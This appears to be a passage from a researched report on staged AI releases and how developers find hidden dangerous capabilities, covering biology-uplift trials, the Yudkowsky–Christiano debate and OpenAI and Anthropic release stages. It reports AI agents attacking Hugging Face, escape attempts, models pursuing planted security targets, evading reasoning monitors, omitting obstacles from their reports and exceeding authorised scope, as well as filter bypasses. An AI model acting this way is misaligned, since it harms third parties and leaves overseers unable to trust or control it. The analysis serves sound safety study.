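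The finding most likely to hold for newer models is the gap between written tests and laboratory work. The models in the trial helped novices only a little, even though they came from companies whose best models were already beating experts on written biology tests. A higher score for a 2026 model is therefore not enough to show that its uplift is higher, and someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

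The average result in a trial of ordinary novices is also a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because the danger comes from a few users with uncommon skill and persistence, as it does with hidden capabilities in general. Suppose one novice in 100 could get an unusually large amount of help from a model. A group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including no such person, and if it did include one, a single extra success would barely change the totals.

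### No known attack

No known biological attack has succeeded because of help from an AI model. This is good evidence that models have not made such attacks easy for everyone who wants to carry one out, but very poor evidence about smaller effects.

Suppose ten people a year make a serious attempt, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The table shows what ten years would look like if AI multiplied that chance by different amounts. The starting figures are invented, but any figures that make attacks rare give similar results.

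| Effect of AI on each attempt | Expected attacks in ten years | Chance of no attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 1.4 times as likely to succeed | 0.014 | 98.6% |
| 2.6 times | 0.026 | 97.4% |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 90.5% |

Even a tenfold uplift would probably go unnoticed for a decade. Someone who initially considered no uplift and a tenfold uplift equally likely would still give the tenfold uplift a 48% probability after ten years without an attack. The example also leaves out people who would attempt an attack only because a model made success seem possible.

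A better reason for calm is that an attacker needs more than a model's advice. More than nine in ten of the trial's participants failed at the laboratory work, even though they had the equipment and materials. An attacker must also obtain the materials, and many companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers and compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences, a practice known as DNA-synthesis screening.

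Screening is especially valuable against hidden capabilities because it works even if nobody knows what a model can do. It works equally well against someone using published weights. But coverage is uneven. Screening has long been voluntary in much of the world, and an attacker needs only one supplier that does not check.

Such barriers reduce the risk of an attack, but uplift from a model still increases it. Suppose an attacker has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and carry out the attack, and has a one in ten chance at each stage. If the stages are independent, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If a model made each stage 1.4 times as likely to succeed, about 2.7 attempts in 1,000 would succeed. If screening kept the first stage as hard as before, about 2 in 1,000 would. So there is a strong case for improving screening, whatever developers do. But because the first sign that all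 the barriers had failed would be an attack, they are a bad reason to wait for users to find dangerous capabilities.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the first critical try

The best-known argument against trial and error concerns AI systems that act against people on their own initiative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes it in MIRI's edition of his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Alignment means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend, and he argues that people must get it right on the "first critical try". This is the first time anyone runs a system so intelligent that it would kill everyone if its alignment had failed, leaving nobody to correct the mistake.

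Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems but doubts that the lessons will hold for stronger ones. A more capable system has more options, so some problems may first appear only when it is already dangerous, and others may return after a fix that worked on a weaker model. His example is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its programmers. If deception falls in the middle of the order in which problems naturally appear, about half of them will come after it. That figure is an illustration, because it follows from the guess about where deception falls.

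He also considers producing the later problems early, in a laboratory. He thinks this would be hard, because developers would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted much of the argument, and he expected no strong consensus about the danger until such systems already posed a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year. He also agreed that the first critical try has to succeed, but objected that Yudkowsky often treated this as if it meant nobody could learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argued that researchers can study small-scale versions of the failures and test remedies on them, as in other sciences. Christiano thought the difficulty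 was more institutional than scientific, because nothing forces a developer to solve the problem before building the next system.

The two therefore agree that nobody should wait for a catastrophe to learn from, but they disagree about how much people can learn about strong systems from weak ones. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model gives each of them some support. The existing tests had missed the model's unwanted actions, as Yudkowsky would expect, but OpenAI then used those actions to build new tests, which is how Christiano thinks the science can advance. In its 2025 account, OpenAI takes a position between the two, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

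Yudkowsky's argument applies less strictly to human misuse, because a biological attack could kill a great many people and still leave others to improve the safeguards. There would usually be a second try. His doubt about whether lessons transfer still applies, however. The trial of novices is informative about the models of 2025, but a model that can direct laboratory equipment might help in ways that no participant experienced.

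Learning from weaker systems also takes time, and Christiano has become more worried about how much time there will be. He joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He says these numbers express his beliefs and are not the output of a model.

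His main concern is that AI systems may soon do all AI research, which he thinks could happen within several months or take several years. In the six months after that, he writes, algorithms could improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That would be close to 20 times the earlier pace. A discovery lag of 36 days, like the one for the Linux flaw that Heelan found with o3, would then cover as much progress as nearly two years did before. Developers would still be studying one model's failures when much stronger models were already running.

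A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes a scenario in which both men would be partly right, because progress stays gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jumps. In that scenario, a long record of successful corrections would give developers confidence just before it stopped being reliable evidence. Christiano now wants developers to slow down as much as safety requires, and he thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level would also take coordination between governments.

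### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's answer

On 3 October 2026 David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, criticised iterative deployment in an essay for *The Atlantic*. According to *The Indian Express*, he had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

Robinson describes iterative deployment as trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his main criticism, that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and his warning that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

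The first part of the charge is hard to dispute, because people can't learn from failures unless some occur. Supporters of iterative deployment could accept this and reply that the failures are small, so Robinson's second claim matters more. His examples include the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents and a model getting around restrictions on its internet access. Asianet Newsable reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the company's "most severe" incident to date.

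These examples are stronger evidence for his criticism of how OpenAI generally works than for a criticism of public release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a company that never released anything could have had the same accident. The examples do show that a developer can fail to contain a capability it is deliberately studying.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. Quoted in People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*, he asks for "layers of redundancy" and slow, careful planning, so that an occasional human error cannot lead to disaster. OpenAI had already endorsed much of this in its 2025 account, where it says it takes its layered approach from aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles, so that every layer would have to fail before an accident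 could happen. Robinson complains that the company has far less redundancy in practice than those industries do.

Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* shows a difficulty in comparing AI with nuclear power and aviation. Those industries learned many of their safety lessons from disasters, some of them more than half a century ago. AI companies can adopt the resulting habits, such as independent checks and backup systems, but AI is too new to have a similar record of accidents to learn from. Robinson argues that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. He also calls for new science to make sure that capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, and so concedes that existing safety engineering would not be enough.

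OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson said the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. For example, OpenAI has paused reinforcement-learning training on its latest models while it strengthens their safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had argued in September that the need for AI to defend against other AI must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

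OpenAI's answer addresses the accusation that it never slows down, but not the more basic problem that a company can pause in response to a danger only after recognising it. OpenAI continued its tests despite two alerts before the Hugging Face attack, and in biology the developer might get no alert at all. A promise to pause is much more useful when the developer has said in advance which test result or event would trigger the pause, because it then does not have to decide under the pressure of a launch.

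### What near misses can teach

People can learn about disasters from near misses, which are events that could have become disasters but did not. Airlines collect reports of near misses from pilots, and the American nuclear regulator estimates how likely each serious fault at a power station was to damage the reactor core.

Near misses are useful to track because they are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer has 20 near misses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having become a catastrophe, so it can expect about one catastrophe every 50 years. If the next model doubles the danger, the developer will see about 40 near misses in the following year and can react. It will most likely see no catastrophes in either year, so counting only those probably wouldn't reveal the increase.

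There is plenty of data on unwanted behaviour by AI agents. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, including attempts to evade monitoring and to break out of closed test environments. Anthropic found that its model Opus 5.5 tried to break out in 1.5% of test runs. At that rate, the developer would expect 15 attempts in 1,000 runs, and could tell fairly quickly whether a new safeguard had halved the number or a new model had doubled it.

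But a count of near misses is informative only if they have the same causes as the disaster. A developer may learn from a thousand clumsy escape attempts how to stop clumsy attempts, but learn little about a model that waits until it is likely to succeed. This is Yudkowsky's objection again, and the incidents so far cannot settle it. Staff who see many alerts come to nothing may also grow confident and start to treat the next one as routine.

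Biological misuse produces far fewer visible near misses. A developer can see suspicious requests to a hosted model, such as those from the accounts Anthropic banned and reported, but it cannot tell how many others it missed. If someone gets help from an open model and then fails in the laboratory, the developer has no record of the attempt. Even a release in the middle of a city can happen without anyone understanding what it was, as in Aum Shinrikyo's failed attack in 1993.

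For this kind of harm, developers have to produce most of the evidence themselves, by experiment. The trial of novices is one way to do this. A more demanding trial would use the newest models and people skilled at getting the most out of them, still working with harmless materials. It would also be slow, since Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published about six months later. A developer that wanted such evidence before a release would therefore have to start with an earlier version of the model and allow for whatever the final version could do better.

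## Releasing in stages to learn before full exposure

In a staged release, a developer expands access to a model in steps between laboratory testing and full release. The aim is for users to discover hidden capabilities while few of them could misuse what they find.

The developer has to decide who gets access at each stage, what to monitor, what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, and what would justify returning to an earlier one. It also has to host the model itself, because it can't take back a model that people have downloaded. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but could not take back the versions it had already released.

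### From sandbox to employees to customers

OpenAI described its own stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. During research, models train and run in sandboxes, closed computing environments without live internet access. In internal deployment, employees use a model for practical work. In external deployment, OpenAI offers it more broadly to people and organisations. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model must pass a safety review to advance.

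OpenAI changes its protections as access widens. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies heavily on containment and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Later, when employees can connect the model to the wider internet, company code and internal systems, OpenAI depends more on alignment and real-time monitoring. It has built a system called Control Room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. This speeds up correction, but someone or something must first notice the problem. A faster shutdown alone would have changed little in the Hugging Face attack, which was over before OpenAI knew of it.

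To move a model to the next stage, OpenAI must judge that the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and a board committee provides oversight. The recommendation is accepted or rejected by OpenAI's leadership, who also run the business that wants to sell the model.

A written argument would make such decisions easier to check. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are full, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of those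 industries.

### What employees found by using a model

OpenAI had to pause its internal trial of the long-running model, and that trial is the clearest published example of a limited stage revealing something that tests had missed. OpenAI's July 2026 account also describes the fixes.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long sessions, and trained this model to do better. A new monitor reviewed each session as a whole, because a series of steps can be harmful even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor could pause the work and prompt the user to look more closely.

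OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

This is good evidence for the value of limited use, since OpenAI's existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker. The replay tested the safeguards on the kind of failure that had inspired them, so it could not show how well they would handle a new kind. OpenAI also gives no figures for the replay and does not say how many employees used the model. Several weeks without reported problems are encouraging, but some capabilities in the public record took users months to find.

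An internal stage also carries risks for outsiders, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which made an extensive search much more affordable.

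According to hugobowne's *Project Glasswing*, a digest of the model's safety documentation, automated classifiers monitor the partners' use for signs of misuse but do not block it. This makes capabilities easier to discover, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. It also makes protection depend on careful vetting and on someone following up the warnings.

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

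The partners' work revealed a great deal about the world's software but, at least publicly, much less about the model. Anthropic already knew at launch that Mythos Preview could find serious flaws, because the model had found thousands by then. Neither announcement reports an ability that the partners discovered and Anthropic's own tests had missed. Anthropic did learn something useful for correction: finding flaws had become so quick that the slow part was checking them, telling the software's maintainers and releasing fixes.

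Anthropic also said that general release would require "highly robust safeguards" against misuse of the model's cyber abilities, and that to its knowledge no developer had yet built them. That condition is hard to check from outside because Anthropic didn't specify a score or event that would satisfy it. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 behind the filters that Amazon's researchers soon got past.

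Anthropic still limited a later model in the less restricted line, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations, rather than widening access from the partners to everyone.

The partners also had limited time to make their repairs, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months and thought those companies might release them without safeguards.

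### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

The staged release of GPT-5.6 began with a request from the American government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of approved partners. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

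The preview opened on 26 June. About 20 organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved each one individually. OpenAI promised in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* to keep testing during the preview. Sol is the most capable of the model's three versions. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released all three broadly on 9 July.

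OpenAI does not appear to have published what the partners found in those 13 days, or which results persuaded it and the government to go ahead. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partners searched thoroughly and found nothing or did little searching.

A later experiment suggests what a preview like this could miss. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. With its production safeguards off, the model went after those targets in 56% of the tests. The preview partners were presumably using the model for their own work with the safeguards on, so they had little chance of seeing this behavior.

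OpenAI complied with the government's request but, as Fortune (2026) reports, did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". The process delays release. The government may also choose partners because it trusts them, and they may not be the people most likely to find a hidden capability.

### Astra's graded access

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by ability as well as by user. It began a broad rollout in September 2026 but reserved the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of "alpha testers". Fortune (2026) reports that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, including the American government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to monitor how the model performed with these testers and widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

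Most of the published evidence for the broad release came from tests. In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards would still have to stop the remaining requests, about one in 12. Astra also made no attempt on the tempting targets.

OpenAI widened access through Daybreak, its programme for cyber defenders. It had introduced two tiers in August, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and research. The table shows what each tier offered at the end of November, according to OpenAI's help page.

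| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
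| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, purpose and ability to strengthen cyber defence. Approved users may not share or resell their access. The reduced refusals are off by default.

In September OpenAI expected Blue to give more defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities. Three months later, Blue alone was not enough, and the rules for GPT-6.2 Astra were stricter still. OpenAI does not appear to have published what the alpha testers found, so it is unclear whether their findings or the models' growing ability alone led to this caution. The newer model was more capable. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to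 Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

This caution inconveniences honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models were already frequently refusing many defenders' requests in August. OpenAI concedes that the tighter limits on GPT-6.2 Astra hinder some legitimate research and make it less useful than its predecessor even for permitted cyber tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Astra's gradual rollout also annoyed ordinary customers and that Altman apologised.

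### A model that did not advance

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November.

The replacement did not fully solve the second problem. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's descriptions of its work omit obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra's do. GPT-6.2 Astra may still be better than the version OpenAI withheld, which the published comparison doesn't cover. But without a stated limit on such omissions, nobody outside the company can judge how much improvement was enough.

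Decisions like these depend on monitoring, which may be getting harder. OpenAI monitors all work in which Astra uses tools for outside customers, checking both the model's written reasoning and its actions. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that the next version is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests. He expects the method to lose most of its value where it matters. For now, monitors that also see a model's actions can catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. But if a model's reasoning becomes less informative, a stage in which monitors detect no problems is weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

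### 200 experts against the public

A small group can search very quickly. In the earlier example, the public made ten skilled attempts a day at a dangerous task, and a success took 100 days on average.

Suppose a developer instead gives access to 200 vetted experts who each make 20 skilled attempts a day. At the same success rate of one in 1,000, they would find the capability about four times in 4,000 daily attempts, with the first success after about six hours on average.

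| Success rate per skilled attempt | Average wait with 200 experts | Average wait with the public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 hours | 100 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 25 days | 27 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 250 days | 274 years |

The experts are 400 times as fast at every rate because they make 400 times as many serious attempts. Even if they divided their time equally among 100 dangerous tasks, they would make 40 attempts a day at each and still search four times as fast as the public.

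A stage in which the experts find nothing is also informative if they searched seriously. These 200 people would make 52,000 attempts in 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's preview. If all of them failed, the rule of three would put the success rate below about one in 17,000. At ten attempts a day, the public would then need nearly five years on average to find the capability. The developer can make this calculation only if it counts serious attempts. The number of partners and the length of a preview are poor substitutes for that count.

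The comparison assumes that the experts are trying to find the dangerous capability. Glasswing's partners mainly wanted to repair their own software. Their work involved many serious attempts to find flaws, but it would reveal almost nothing about what the model can do in biology. A developer worried about biological misuse would need to recruit different people and give them different tasks.

### What a small group misses

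The 4,000 daily attempts are less independent than the calculation assumes, because experts with similar training tend to fail in the same ways.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a particular hidden capability, and a 20% chance that finding it would take an approach that none of the 200 experts would think of. After a long search without success, the chance that the model has the capability falls to about 1%, and it stays there however long the same people keep searching. More attempts make it less likely that the experts missed the capability through bad luck, but they can't reveal one that takes an approach none of the experts would try.

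Adding people with different backgrounds is a better remedy. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators' staff will get access to some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, partly to find failures the company may not have anticipated. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. This should reduce the blind spots that come from working in one company, though all four evaluators specialize in studying AI and may share assumptions that a hacker or a biologist would not.

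A panel of specialists can't reproduce the variety of public use, which exposed GPT-4o's flattery and many unexpected abuses of GPT-3. A vetted group is especially unlikely to reveal what fraudsters, lonely people or bored teenagers will do with a model, because vetting keeps most of them out. Gradually adding ordinary users can help reveal these uses, provided the developer waits long enough at each step to learn from the new users.

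Vetted users may also leak or misuse their access. If one of the 200 experts is hostile and works as hard as the rest, that person will take 50 days on average to find the capability. The honest experts will almost certainly find it first. But if the developer then takes 15 days to block it, the hostile expert has about a 26% chance of finding it independently before the block. That is close to the 29% chance of misuse in the earlier public search example.

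If the developer suspends the group's access within a day of the first discovery, the chance falls to about 2.5%. Suspending access is much easier with 200 people whose identities the developer knows than with hundreds of millions of users. But an expert who has already copied a working attack can still use it after losing access, and anyone who secretly shares an account lets in people the developer never vetted.
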